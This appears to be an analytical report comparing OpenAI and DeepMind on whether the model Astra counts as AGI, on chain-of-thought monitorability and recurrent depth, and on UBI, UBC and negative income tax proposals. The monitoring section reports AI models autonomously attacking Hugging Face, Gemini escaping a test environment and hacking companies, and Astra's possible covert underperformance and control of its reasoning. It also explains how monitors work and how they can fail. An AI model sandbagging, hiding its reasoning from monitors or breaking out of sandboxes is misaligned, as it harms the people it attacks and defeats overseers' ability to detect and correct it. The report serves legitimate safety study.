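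Even a human score would not be enough, because the charter refers to most economically valuable work. Astra's 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, is extraordinary, but few people earn a living solving such problems. Somebody would have to sample tasks from the whole economy and weight them by value.

The Next Web reported the closest thing to such a measure in the coverage. The testing company Artificial Analysis found that OpenAI's Astra did worse on an economically weighted set of tasks, apparently compared with Sol, although it improved at long pieces of knowledge work. On Artificial Analysis's overall index, Astra scored about the same as Sol and below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, so anyone who called Astra AGI because of its score on that index would have to call Fable 5.1 AGI too.

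The published results provide a good deal of evidence about reasoning and some about learning, two of the ten faculties in DeepMind's March framework. They include no comparison with a representative sample of adults across the ten faculties, and no test that is clearly about social cognition. Astra's perfect score at retrieving details from very long texts is relevant to memory, but it doesn't show that the model can remember a user's affairs for a year.

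| Standard | Evidence on Astra | What is missing | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | 41.4% on AutomationBench, 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use | Human scores on the same tasks; a sample of work weighted by value | Not shown |
| DeepMind's March framework | Very high scores in mathematics and science; efficient learning in ARC-AGI-3 | Tests of all ten faculties, with adults taking the same tests | Not shown, and one weak faculty would be enough to fail |
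| Legg's minimal AGI | The same results | A full set of typical tasks, then months of searching for failures | Not shown |
| The institute's definition, read literally | The same results, and new theorems about prime numbers | Evidence for the whole range of human thought | Not shown, and the hardest to meet |
| Brockman's threshold | Computer use; notes that the model keeps during long tasks | An agreed threshold | Left to each reader |

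Legg's test could not have been complete when he spoke, because Astra had been out for 13 days and no outside team could have spent months searching the released model for weaknesses. So he was giving an expert's judgement of the model, as Brockman was. Legg's position is easier to defend only because he was doubting a claim, and the person who says a system has passed a threshold normally has to supply the evidence.

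The scores themselves also warrant some caution. The Next Web cites a Fortune reporter who compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post and found five altered figures. Astra's rate of false statements on one internal test changed from 4.2% to 2%, then back to 4.2%. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points from run to run. Changes of that size don't affect any of the table's conclusions, which are limited instead by missing comparisons.

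### What outside experts think

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra matched all human cognitive abilities. He said he would eat his hat if nobody found "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do" that Astra could not. He is in effect predicting that Astra would fail Legg's search for weaknesses. Johnson also doubts that Astra is AGI, but her reason is that she thinks the term has no definition stable enough to judge by.

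Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, in *Scientific American*, reports the view of Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI and has used Astra. He says the model does nothing he couldn't do himself, only faster, and lacks a creative spark. This is a strong objection to calling Astra full AGI. Under OpenAI's definition, however, it supports the AGI claim, since a system that does a skilled researcher's work faster may well be outperforming the researcher.

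Another AGI pioneer, Joscha Bach, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not have to read the whole internet or use so much computing power for a simple query. Neither lab's definition includes such efficiency. ARC Prize's comes closer, because it requires a system that can learn any skill "as efficiently as a human can".

Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI". His example was an AI that needed three hours of supervision to move his old playlists to Spotify, but that was GPT-5.6, so it is not evidence about Astra.

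Forrester, by contrast, argues that AGI has arrived but is barely competent. It accuses independent critics of changing the criteria for AGI, and the charge partly applies to a list of ten tasks that Marcus drew up with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher. They regard success at eight as strong evidence of generality. One task is to write an Oscar-worthy screenplay, which hardly any well-educated adult could do, so failing it is weak evidence against minimal AGI. Others, such as laughing at the right moments in a film, are much more ordinary.

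Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser, "We got AGI when we started to have language." He means generality rather than skill. Early language models were clumsy, but they could attempt almost anything a person put into words, whereas a pocket calculator is superhuman only at arithmetic. He had made the case with the computer scientist Peter Norvig in 2023, three years before Brockman's briefing. His view complicates the comparison between the two labs because, although he works at Google, he is further from Legg on this question than Brockman is.

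### Disagreements about words and about Astra

One way to tell a disagreement about the word "AGI" from a disagreement about a model is to fix a definition and see whether people still disagree. Agüera y Arcas and Goertzel might agree on everything Astra can and can't do, and still differ over whether to call it AGI because they use the word differently. Walsh's prediction is about the model itself, so one well-chosen task could test it.

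Brockman and Legg disagree about both the meaning of AGI and what Astra can do. Much of the disagreement is about meaning, because Brockman was talking about an era and what most people would count as AGI, while Legg has spent years trying to give the term a definite meaning. But Legg then applied OpenAI's definition and said that Astra doesn't meet it, which a difference in vocabulary can't explain. If Brockman believes that Astra outperforms people at most economically valuable work, one of them is wrong. Brockman never says he believes this in the interview or in the briefing remarks that reporters quoted. Kagi News attributed that belief to OpenAI by adding the charter's definition to a claim that Brockman had made without one.

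Legg gave the same forecast in December 2025 and September 2026. The institute's later essay on artificial symbiotic intelligence also treated AGI as still to come. Agüera y Arcas co-wrote it, so he either uses the term in more than one sense or accepted his co-authors' usage.

OpenAI's language has been less consistent. Kahn reports that Altman wrote in January 2025 that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it", and around the same time called AGI "a very sloppy term". By September 2026, Brockman thought OpenAI had reached AGI but declined to declare it officially. It is unclear whether the company has since made that claim itself.

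## Must an AI model's reasoning stay readable?

DeepMind's safety researchers and OpenAI's leadership both say they want people to be able to read an AI model's reasoning. Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan argue for this in their institute essay, and OpenAI relies on reading its own models' reasoning to catch misbehaviour. The two sides disagree about how much readability developers must lose as models improve, and what developers should have to do about it, which is a narrower dispute than the Chinese reports of the launch suggested. Astra matters to the argument because it was harder to monitor than its predecessors in OpenAI's own tests.

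### What a chain of thought reveals

An AI model can do only a limited amount of computation before it produces its next piece of text. To solve a harder problem, it writes down an intermediate result, reads that back as input and continues from there. *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) compares this to the working people jot down for a hard maths problem. The model needs the notes to reach the answer, so anyone who reads them has a good chance of seeing what it is doing.

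A second AI model often reads the reasoning. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes monitors that review an agent's actions and the text in which it plans them, so that they can stop the agent before it does harm. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that reading the reasoning can work far better than watching actions and final outputs alone.

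Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, reports that in July several OpenAI models autonomously attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, told Kahn that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways OpenAI and outside evaluators could work out what had happened.

The written reasoning is still an incomplete record. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes tests in which the chain of thought was not always faithful, meaning true to what led the model to its answer.

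In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026), Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI distinguish two ways a chain of thought can fail a monitor. It may leave out the relevant information, or include it in a form the monitor can't understand. They also argue that an incomplete record can be good enough. A model doing long multiplication may not write that 2 × 2 = 4, but a monitor that knows this can still follow the calculation. OpenAI therefore measures monitorability, defined here as how well a monitor can predict something about the model's behaviour from its reasoning, and cares about completeness only where it affects those predictions.

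Developers can also damage the record by rewarding a model for reasoning that looks good, since the model may learn to write such reasoning whatever it goes on to do. OpenAI tries to avoid this but has disclosed that it accidentally graded the chains of thought of several models before GPT-5.5. It found no clear loss of monitorability, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

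### How recurrent depth lets a model write less

Most language models are transformers, which produce text in a repeating cycle:

1. The model turns each piece of text, called a token, into a list of numbers.
2. Those numbers pass through a stack of layers in order, and each layer changes them.
3. The model uses the result from the top layer to choose the next token.
4. It adds that token to the text and starts again at the bottom layer.

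In a transformer, results from the upper layers can get back to the lower ones only as a written token. A calculation too long for one pass through the layers therefore has to appear partly in the text. This is why Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that "thinking out loud is necessary for hard tasks".

Recurrent depth changes the second step by sending the numbers through the same block of layers two or more times before they continue to the top. People can't read these numbers as they can read text. Reusing the layers lets the model do more computation without getting bigger. According to Hashim, the commercial appeal is better performance from a smaller and cheaper model.

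Opaque serial depth measures how much the model can do in this way. It counts only steps that have to wait for the previous one, since a transformer can do a huge amount of work in parallel. For example, if each layer counts as one step, a hypothetical model with 60 layers does at most 60 steps between written tokens. If a block of 40 of those layers runs eight times instead of once, the seven extra passes add 280 steps and raise the maximum to 340.

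| Invented design | Calculation | Most steps between readable tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 60 layers, no loop | 60 | 60 |
| A 40-layer block runs twice | 60 + 1 × 40 | 100 |
| A 40-layer block runs eight times | 60 + 7 × 40 | 340 |
| The model goes through all 60 layers 1,000 times without writing a token | 1,000 × 60 | 60,000 |

In the last row, the model sends the numbers from the top layer straight back to the bottom one instead of turning them into a token. This design worries safety researchers most, and they call the unreadable reasoning it might produce "neuralese". Its total grows for as long as the model thinks, whereas the total with the loop stays at 340 because the model still writes a token at the end of each trip.

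Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah proposed the measure in March 2026 in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They count elementary operations because researchers don't agree on what makes up a layer. Adding four numbers, for example, takes two steps, because two pairs can be added at the same time and then their sums added together. By this count, the depth of Google's open Gemma 3 models is at most 4,490 for the smallest and 11,662 for the largest. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps to the largest model's total.

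These figures are upper limits, because a network's true depth is that of the shallowest calculation that would give the same results, and finding that calculation is probably impractical. The figures also depend on a judgement about which parts of a model's computation people can read, and for some designs that judgement changes them enormously.

### What Shah and Dragan want developers to do

Shah co-wrote that paper six months before the DeepMind Institute published his essay with Dragan. He and his co-authors suggested that developers may want to avoid recurrent designs so that people can keep learning how a model reasons by reading its chain of thought. In the essay, Shah and Dragan use this research to make an argument about policy.

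Phoenix reports that Shah and Dragan think competition may weaken companies' incentive to make their models more transparent, and that regulation could help. They don't see this as a reason to stop building more capable models. They regard losing transparency as a choice, and believe the industry can keep improving its models if developers provide for transparency when they design them.

The essay appears to suggest that developers either keep opaque serial depth below some limit or show that people can monitor a less transparent system as well as a more transparent one. This is more flexible than a ban on recurrent depth, which would treat a model that loops twice the same as one that loops a hundred times.

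*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone who knows a model's design, its training recipe and how its developer intends to run it can work out its depth before training starts. A limit on depth could therefore let a regulator or safety team object before the company had paid for the training.

Sheffield and colleagues, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, also propose rules for what counts as readable. The model must have learned to produce that type of output by imitating material people can understand, such as text, code or images. It may not add new symbols or raw numbers to its vocabulary, and its developer may not alter it to use ordinary tokens as a code for something else. The rules are deliberately lenient about ordinary training, even when it makes a chain of thought hard to follow in practice.

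That permissiveness makes the measure easy to apply, but it also lets a model's reasoning become much less informative while its depth stays the same. Sheffield and colleagues therefore want developers to report depth alongside direct tests of monitorability. Shah and Dragan's second option is closer to what people want to know, but it is harder to enforce because somebody has to choose the tests, and a company could choose ones its model passes.

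If the essay criticises Astra's quick release, as Phoenix reported, the criticism fits the essay's point about competition. OpenAI had already reported the kind of decline that Phoenix says worried Shah and Dragan, so they would agree with OpenAI on that point even if they criticised its release of Astra.

### The dispute over Astra's design

The public argument began on 1 September with The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*, which relied on an anonymous source for its account of recurrent depth. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher who later co-wrote the Redwood Research paper, said that if the report was true, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, thought the company seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. Marcus (2026) made a similar charge in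 *Red Alert*.

Any red line was informal. The closest thing to a shared commitment was the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues, which described readable reasoning as a fragile opportunity for AI safety and urged developers to study how to preserve it. The paper also asked developers to evaluate and report their models' monitorability. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, notes that under the European Union's code of practice, this reporting takes the form of a filing to the EU's AI Office. Developers can study and report monitorability while still using some recurrent depth.

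People on every side of the later dispute had signed that paper. Shah, Dragan and Shane Legg signed it, as did Greenblatt and Jakub Pachocki, the OpenAI chief scientist who had to answer the critics.

Pachocki replied on X that "we care deeply" about chain-of-thought monitoring and that OpenAI had worked to preserve it since its first reasoning models. He didn't deny that Astra uses recurrence. He said the depth of computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023, and promised more design details later. He expected monitoring to become harder even without changes in architecture, but said OpenAI had ways to strengthen it and that doing so was a core goal of its research.

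If GPT-4 had been the 60-layer model in the invented example, Pachocki's factor of two would allow up to 120 steps. The 40-layer block could run twice, for a total of 100 steps, but a third pass would bring the total to 140. Astra could also have fewer layers and more loops. Pachocki's figure limits the total but doesn't show how much of it comes from recurrence, and he gave no calculation that outsiders could check. His baseline was a model from three years earlier, so the figure also doesn't show how Astra compares with its immediate predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

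Several OpenAI researchers accused The Information of causing undue alarm. Kahn reports that they argued the company had limited its use of the technique so that the model's reasoning stayed readable. Hashim mostly accepts this for Astra. He reasons that if each step is at most twice as deep as GPT-4's, the model must still write down much of its thinking, which "would hardly count as neuralese".

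This reply doesn't address the worry about precedent. Several of the experts Kahn consulted were less concerned about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Once a company has built a loop, it can take the technique further just by running the loop more times, and each increase may look small compared with the last. Wildeford called OpenAI's use of the technique "potentially reckless". Pachocki seems to share part of this fear, since Constantin reports that he has also warned against a race to build models that nobody can monitor.

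### What OpenAI found when it tested Astra

In April, Guan and colleagues wrote that OpenAI would publish monitorability results for its future frontier reasoning models as long as monitoring remained an important part of its safety strategy. OpenAI kept that promise in the system card, or safety document, for Astra, although the results were unwelcome. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, quotes the card at length. OpenAI tested three kinds of monitor, which differ in what they can read.

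| Monitor | What it reads | Result for Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning only | The model's inputs and its chain of thought | Catches less than it did with earlier models |
| Actions only | The inputs, the model's outputs, its use of tools and what they return | Works better than before |
| Full context | All of these | Still reliable in practice, according to OpenAI's Tomek Korbak, but misses some sabotage in tests |

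OpenAI uses the full-context monitor in its products, so Astra is still monitored despite the decline in the first row. But some kinds of misbehaviour are hard to detect from a model's actions alone. A model that deliberately does badly on a test produces the same wrong answers as one that can't do better, and only its reasoning may show the difference. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform covertly.

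The card also reports how well models can control their chains of thought, for example by writing them in a particular way when a developer asks. OpenAI wants this ability to be low, because a model that can't shape its reasoning on request probably can't disguise it either. Astra succeeded in 60.9% of cases with chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. As recently as March, OpenAI had found models' reasoning "generally interpretable and easy to monitor", but it also named such control as one way monitoring might eventually fail.

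Britain's AI Security Institute tested how well Astra solves maths problems without writing out any reasoning. It estimated that Astra can solve problems that take people about 30 minutes. Judging by Astra's general ability, the LessWrong commentator would have expected five to nine minutes. The estimate may be too high, because Astra could have seen some of the problems in training. The institute had little time and did not complete its tests of how well people can monitor Astra as an agent.

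In a more reassuring test, OpenAI asked Astra to solve maths problems on the side without alerting a monitor, and a full-context monitor looking for such problems always detected them. OpenAI takes this as evidence that Astra can't hide complex reasoning inside ordinary text. The commentator is less reassured, because notes can help a model without revealing a bad purpose.

Tests like these can mislead. In one of OpenAI's earlier evaluations, monitorability seemed to fall as training went on, but Guan and colleagues traced the drop to chance. The test compares how often a model misbehaves with and without a prompt that encourages it, using 30 attempts at each problem with the prompt and 30 without. With so few attempts, some problems show a difference by luck, and the monitor's score then drops because it missed an effect that didn't exist. The researchers now use 60% of the attempts to select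 problems with a real effect and the other 40% to measure monitorability. Astra's decline is probably not due to chance alone, because it appears in several different tests.

OpenAI wrote that if future models declined in a similar way, it would soon have "significantly reduced confidence in detecting many forms of misaligned behaviors" with its current monitors. It is investigating why Astra has more control over its reasoning and whether later training runs can reverse this. It is also studying alternatives, such as monitoring the numbers inside the network, but admitted "real uncertainty" about whether any of this will work.

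The commentator thinks OpenAI should already have lost some of that confidence. Pachocki has written that the company's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring is "progressively diminishing", yet this monitoring remains OpenAI's main bet. Parts of the system card also use Astra's chain of thought as evidence that the model behaves well, and that evidence is weaker if the chain of thought is less informative. Still, the commentator believes people read too much into the news about recurrent depth, and that claiming Astra already reasons in neuralese could encourage other companies to give up on readability.

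### Is the decline inevitable?

Korbak, the 2025 paper's first author, had since gone to work for OpenAI. After Astra's release, he attributed the decline to "a jump in intelligence" and ruled out changes in architecture and direct pressure on the chain of thought as causes. If he was right, a limit on opaque serial depth would not have prevented the decline, and Shah and Dragan's first option would not have detected it. Their second option would have, at least if it had tested whether a monitor could learn as much from Astra's reasoning as from Sol's.

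The LessWrong commentator doubts that intelligence explains the whole drop. It was larger than earlier trends suggested, and apparently nobody had predicted it. It was also greatest on tests where the model had a reason to hide its thinking, although the commentator concedes that rising ability alone could produce this pattern. Recurrent depth must also contribute, even if OpenAI is right that the effect is small.

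OpenAI returned to the question on 10 November with *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Pachocki, Korbak and others. The paper examines four possible influences: pretraining (the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text), architecture, reinforcement learning (a later stage that rewards successful answers) and training on data generated by other models.

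The researchers used two proxies for monitorability. The first is how much a model can do without a chain of thought, since it doesn't have to write down steps it can complete without one. The second is how well it can control the chain of thought it writes. Both abilities rose sharply in Astra.

The first proxy, how much models did without written reasoning, was higher if their pretrained base model had lower perplexity, meaning it predicted text better. Some architectural changes had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data could increase the second proxy. OpenAI calls both proxies imperfect. They measure what a model could leave out or disguise, but a model with those abilities may still write everything down. Even so, the researchers concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

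This explanation is more complicated than the one Korbak gave in September. It adds architecture as a cause, although that doesn't show that Astra's small amount of recurrence did much harm. The finding about reinforcement learning is also new. According to the LessWrong commentary, OpenAI's research in March had found that such training reduces a model's control over its reasoning. Both findings could be correct if the effect depends on the kind of training. Developers may then have more influence over it than the phrase "a jump in intelligence" implies.

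Better prediction is the hardest cause to avoid, because it is what developers are trying to achieve. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that base models with lower perplexity consistently lead to models that can do more without writing out their reasoning. If this relationship holds, a lab will lose some monitorability with each better model even if it doesn't change its architecture. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trend in the British institute's tests of frontier models before release, where many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

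Some evidence also supports Shah and Dragan. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's final output. This stage doesn't involve a monitor, so the model doesn't practise evading one. Bakker, Anwar and their colleagues tried it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor for different reasons, and monitorability improved in all three. It also helped with models whose reasoning nobody had damaged. It is unclear whether the method would work on a model as capable as Astra, but the results make it harder to argue that developers can do nothing about declining monitorability.

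OpenAI expects monitoring to get harder and is looking for ways to slow or offset this. Shah and Dragan think developers can prevent it but may need regulation to push them. The positions are compatible, and OpenAI's research into training that encourages monitorability would serve both. They differ over developers' obligations. Shah and Dragan would put the burden of proof on the developer of a less transparent model, whereas OpenAI released one after disclosing the decline in monitorability.

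### Do Google's own models meet the standard?

The reasoning of at least one Google model might not stay readable. DiffusionGemma, a relative of the company's Gemma 4 models, drafts a block of text and refines it over many steps instead of writing one token after another. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) applies Shah's measure to the model and gets two very different results.

If nobody can read what passes between the steps, the upper limit on DiffusionGemma's opaque serial depth is 608,016. That is 28.6 times the limit of 21,235 for the corresponding Gemma 4 model, an ordinary transformer. If the intermediate steps count as readable, the limit for the same model doing the same calculations falls to 23,571, or 1.1 times the Gemma 4 figure.

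Readable drafts aren't enough for the lower figure to apply, because DiffusionGemma also passes lists of numbers from one step to the next. The Redwood Research rules exclude raw numbers, so the higher figure would probably apply under them. If Pachocki's factor of two is right, DiffusionGemma would then be much further from a comparable transformer than Astra is from GPT-4. The two ratios aren't strictly comparable, because one compares upper limits that researchers calculated and the other is an executive's summary. DiffusionGemma also isn't one of Google's frontier models, so less depends on whether people can monitor it.

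Shah and Dragan's second option might still permit DiffusionGemma, since its final chains of thought look much like those of ordinary models. They also seem to want developers to provide evidence such as research into how transparent an unusual design is.

Gemini, Google's frontier model family, is the more important case. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated depths for Gemma 3, and the DiffusionGemma research covers Gemma 4, but neither gives a figure for Gemini. Gemini is also missing from the British institute's comparison of what models can do without written reasoning, at least as it appears in Astra's system card. Google has practical reasons to care about monitoring Gemini. *Suspicious Minds*, a 2026 article by Winter and Cullen O'Keefe, lists a recent incident in which Gemini broke out of an outside company's testing environment and hacked several companies.

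Without those figures, no one can tell whether Google's best models are easier to monitor than OpenAI's. Shah and Dragan could be right about the standard even if their employer fails to meet it. draganover wants every frontier lab to publish how its models' ability to work without a chain of thought changes as their base models improve, and names OpenAI as the one that already has.

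## Do the two labs propose different ways to share the gains from AI?

DeepMind economists and OpenAI's leadership have both published ideas for sharing the gains from AI. According to the Greek site Techgear, the DeepMind Institute prefers universal basic capital (ownership stakes for everyone) to universal basic income (regular cash payments to everyone, whatever they earn). But a DeepMind research paper with the same title as the institute's economics essay recommends a negative income tax, a payment to people on low incomes that shrinks as their earnings rise. Of the two labs, only OpenAI has formally proposed giving every citizen a stake.

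### Does the institute prefer universal basic capital?

In their essay for the institute, Jacobs and Imas judge eleven economic policies by four criteria:

- Agency and democratic empowerment: how much influence people would have over their own lives and over politics.
- Welfare and resilience: how well people would live, and how well they could withstand a shock.
- Feasibility and implementation: whether a government could adopt the policy and run it.
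- Durability across scenarios: whether the policy would still work if AI disrupted the economy much more, or much less, than expected.

Ranking the policies on the four criteria requires deciding how much each criterion matters. UBC could easily do better than UBI on agency, because shareholders can vote, but worse on feasibility, because a government has to acquire the assets before it can hand them out. Jacobs and Imas present the essay as a roadmap for managing the transition to AGI, and no preferred policy appears in either their own summary or the one on the DeepMind Institute's home page.

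Techgear may have relied on a passage that favours UBC on one of these criteria, or on Constantin's summary of the launch. Any preference for UBC would be the two economists' own, not the institute's. The research paper is better evidence of what DeepMind's economists would do first, and it recommends neither UBC nor UBI as the foundation.

### How the three payments work

An invented example makes the differences easier to see. Suppose a government can choose one of three schemes:

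1. A UBI pays everyone $12,000 a year.
2. A negative income tax guarantees $12,000 to someone with no earnings and takes back 50 cents of it for every dollar the person earns. The payment is therefore $12,000 minus half of earnings, and it reaches zero at $24,000.
3. Under UBC, everyone receives $100,000 in shares that return 4% a year.

| Annual earnings | UBI | Negative income tax | Return on the stake |
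|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $12,000 | $12,000 | $4,000 |
| $10,000 | $12,000 | $7,000 | $4,000 |
| $24,000 | $12,000 | $0 | $4,000 |
| $40,000 | $12,000 | $0 | $4,000 |
| Total for these four people | $48,000 | $19,000 | $16,000 |

The UBI looks more than twice as expensive as the negative income tax partly because the comparison leaves out the taxes that recipients would pay to help fund it. With a 50% tax on all earnings, the person who earns $10,000 would receive $12,000 from the UBI, pay $5,000 in tax and end up with $17,000. Under the negative income tax, the same person would keep the $10,000 and receive $7,000, which also makes $17,000.

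The schemes differ more in what the government has to know. Officials need little more than a list of residents to pay a UBI, but for a negative income tax they must also know what each person earned, and find out soon enough to help somebody who lost a job last month.

If the payment shrinks by 50% of any extra earnings, someone who earns another $1,000 is only $500 better off. At a 25% rate, that person would keep $750, which makes extra work more attractive, but payments would continue up to earnings of $48,000 and the scheme would cost more.

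The return on the stake depends on how the shares perform, not on what the owner earns. At first it pays a person without a job a third of what the cash schemes do. If the shares triple in value and still return 4%, the payment rises to $12,000, as much as the UBI, and each person also owns assets worth $300,000. If the shares lose half their value, the payment falls to $2,000.

UBC therefore works best if AI makes companies very profitable, and it helps least those who lose their income before those profits arrive. Share prices can also rise years before dividends do, so a stake that has tripled in value may not yet pay three times the dividends.

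### Why the DeepMind paper chose a negative income tax

In the research paper, Jacobs and Imas assess twenty-four labour, welfare and tax policies, more than double the number in the essay. They test the policies against futures ranging from one in which AI causes temporary disruption while people move between jobs to a "post-labour asymptote", a theoretical limit at which the economy no longer needs human work. They recommend introducing policies in phases, with a negative income tax as the foundation and targeted industrial policy in support, and call this a "least regret" strategy.

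In decision theory, regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best available choice would have in the same circumstances. A cautious planner who can't predict the future may choose the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest. The paper may use the phrase more loosely, but the formal definition shows why a planner might choose a policy that isn't the best in every future. The scores below, out of ten, are invented.

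| Policy | Mild disruption | Severe disruption | No human work | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBI | 4 | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| Negative income tax | 8 | 8 | 7 | 2 |
| UBC | 5 | 6 | 9 | 3 |

If human work disappears, UBC is the best choice with 9 points, and a government that chose the negative income tax would be 2 points worse off. But if disruption is mild, the negative income tax is the best choice, 3 points ahead of UBC and 4 ahead of UBI.

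A negative income tax could plausibly win such a comparison because its payments adjust without a new law. In the household example, it costs $19,000 while three of the four people have jobs. If all four lose their earnings, each receives $12,000 and the total rises to $48,000, which is what a UBI would have cost from the start.

The main weakness of the negative income tax appears in the extreme case where nobody earns a wage, because the government then can't pay for the guarantee by taxing wages. It has to tax the owners of capital or own some capital itself, which makes the argument for a public stake much stronger. That may be one reason to introduce policies in phases.

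#### The evaluation method and its limits

Jacobs and Imas used what they call an "automated, multi-agent evaluation methodology". In such methods, several AI agents assess each option, often in different roles, and a program combines their judgements. Agents can make many assessments and apply the same instructions every time. Judging 24 policies in five scenarios on four criteria would require 480 assessments, which would tire a panel of economists and might make their judgements less consistent.

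The results are still opinions about policies, though, and collecting more of them would not test the policies. Agents have real evidence for judging the mild scenarios, because governments have run welfare and tax programmes through ordinary recessions. But nobody has observed an economy without human work, so the scores are least reliable in the futures where the choice of policy probably matters most.

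Agreement among the agents could also mislead. If they run on the same model, or on models trained on much the same text, they will tend to make the same mistakes, so agreement among ten of them is weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent economists. Economists have written about negative income taxes for decades, while UBC is newer and has a smaller literature, so the agents may have been trained on more arguments for the older policy.

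Small changes in the scores can change the recommendation. If the negative income tax scored 5 instead of 7 in the future without human work, its largest regret would rise from 2 to 4 and UBC would be recommended instead. The recommendation would be more convincing if it stayed the same with a different model, different instructions to the agents and different weights for the criteria, and if human economists who judged a sample of the policies reached similar results.

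#### Do the essay and the paper agree?

The essay and the paper approach the problem in the same way, by comparing many policies and considering whether each would hold up in very different futures. The essay's criteria of welfare and agency also correspond to the paper's stated aims, which are to protect consumers' welfare and to "democratise the gains of technological progress". The paper covers thirteen more policies, so a policy that ranked first in the essay could still have ranked below one that the essay left out.

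It is less certain that the two make the same recommendation. The paper advocates a negative income tax, while the essay's summary describes an evaluation and a roadmap. Because they share a title and overlap in subject, they probably make similar recommendations. If so, Techgear compared two of the options, UBC and UBI, but left out the main recommendation.

### What OpenAI proposed in April

OpenAI had made its own proposals on 6 April 2026, five months before the institute opened, in a 13-page paper whose subtitle includes the phrase "ideas to keep people first". Its central economic idea is a Public Wealth Fund. Nathan Gardels, the editor-in-chief of Noema Magazine, quotes the passage on the fund at length in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. According to that passage, the fund would give every citizen "a stake in AI-driven economic growth", including people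 who own no investments.

Governments and AI companies would first agree on how to provide the fund's initial money or shares. The fund would then buy a diversified set of long-term assets, both in AI companies and in the wider group of firms that adopt AI. Finally, it could pay the returns directly to citizens.

OpenAI's phrase about a stake in AI-driven growth is nearly identical to the one Constantin used five months later to summarise the institute's launch. The match could be a coincidence, or Constantin may have used a familiar phrase. Since readers could have seen much the same promise attributed to either lab, it is a poor basis for contrasting them.

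The public wealth fund was one of many proposals from OpenAI. *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company wanted to rethink everything from the tax system to the length of the workday. The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026) adds a four-day week and safety nets that would start automatically. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) also lists faster development of the electricity grid.

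Like a negative income tax, those automatic safety nets would spend more when the economy gets worse, without waiting for politicians to act. But a negative income tax responds to each person's earnings, so it would help someone who lost income while the national figures still looked healthy sooner than a safety net with an economy-wide trigger, such as the unemployment rate. Both labs' authors also want some form of industrial policy, meaning deliberate government support for particular kinds of economic activity, and OpenAI's title echoes DeepMind's recommendation of it.

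#### How firmly OpenAI stands behind it

OpenAI calls the paper's ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" on the web page that introduces it, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), and invites others to refine or challenge them. Altman told Axios that the ideas were a starting point, and the institute's disclaimer describes its essays in much the same way.

OpenAI issued its paper under the company's name, without named authors, according to *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), a machine-written entry in the progress.org wiki. Two economists put their names to the institute's essay. A critic can therefore fairly treat the wealth fund as OpenAI's proposal, but not the negative income tax as Google's.

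OpenAI also supported the discussion by offering research grants of up to $100,000, up to $1 million in credits for using its models, and meetings at a new workshop in Washington. By 9 June it had received more than 400 responses and stopped accepting new ones. The grants and credits are for research into the ideas, and are tiny compared with what any of the policies would cost.

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, promises in *Economic Futures in the Age of AI* to help governments build the capacity to run such programmes, because even the best design fails "if the infrastructure to run it doesn't exist". Jacobs and Imas's feasibility criterion covers the same problem, which is serious for a negative income tax because of the records the tax requires.

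#### What critics objected to

OpenAI acknowledged its own interest in the subject, warning in a passage of the paper quoted by The Decoder that the gains could end up "within a small number of firms like OpenAI". In a hostile review, Futurism accused OpenAI of tying the public's wellbeing to the technology industry's booms and busts when it could have backed an expansion of UBI or unemployment insurance.

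The household example supports part of this objection, because the payment from the stake could halve in the year its owner lost a job. OpenAI's plan reduces this risk by spreading the fund's investments beyond AI companies, but a broad fall in the stock market would still reduce the fund's value. The objection is weaker against the whole package, because OpenAI also proposed stronger safety nets.

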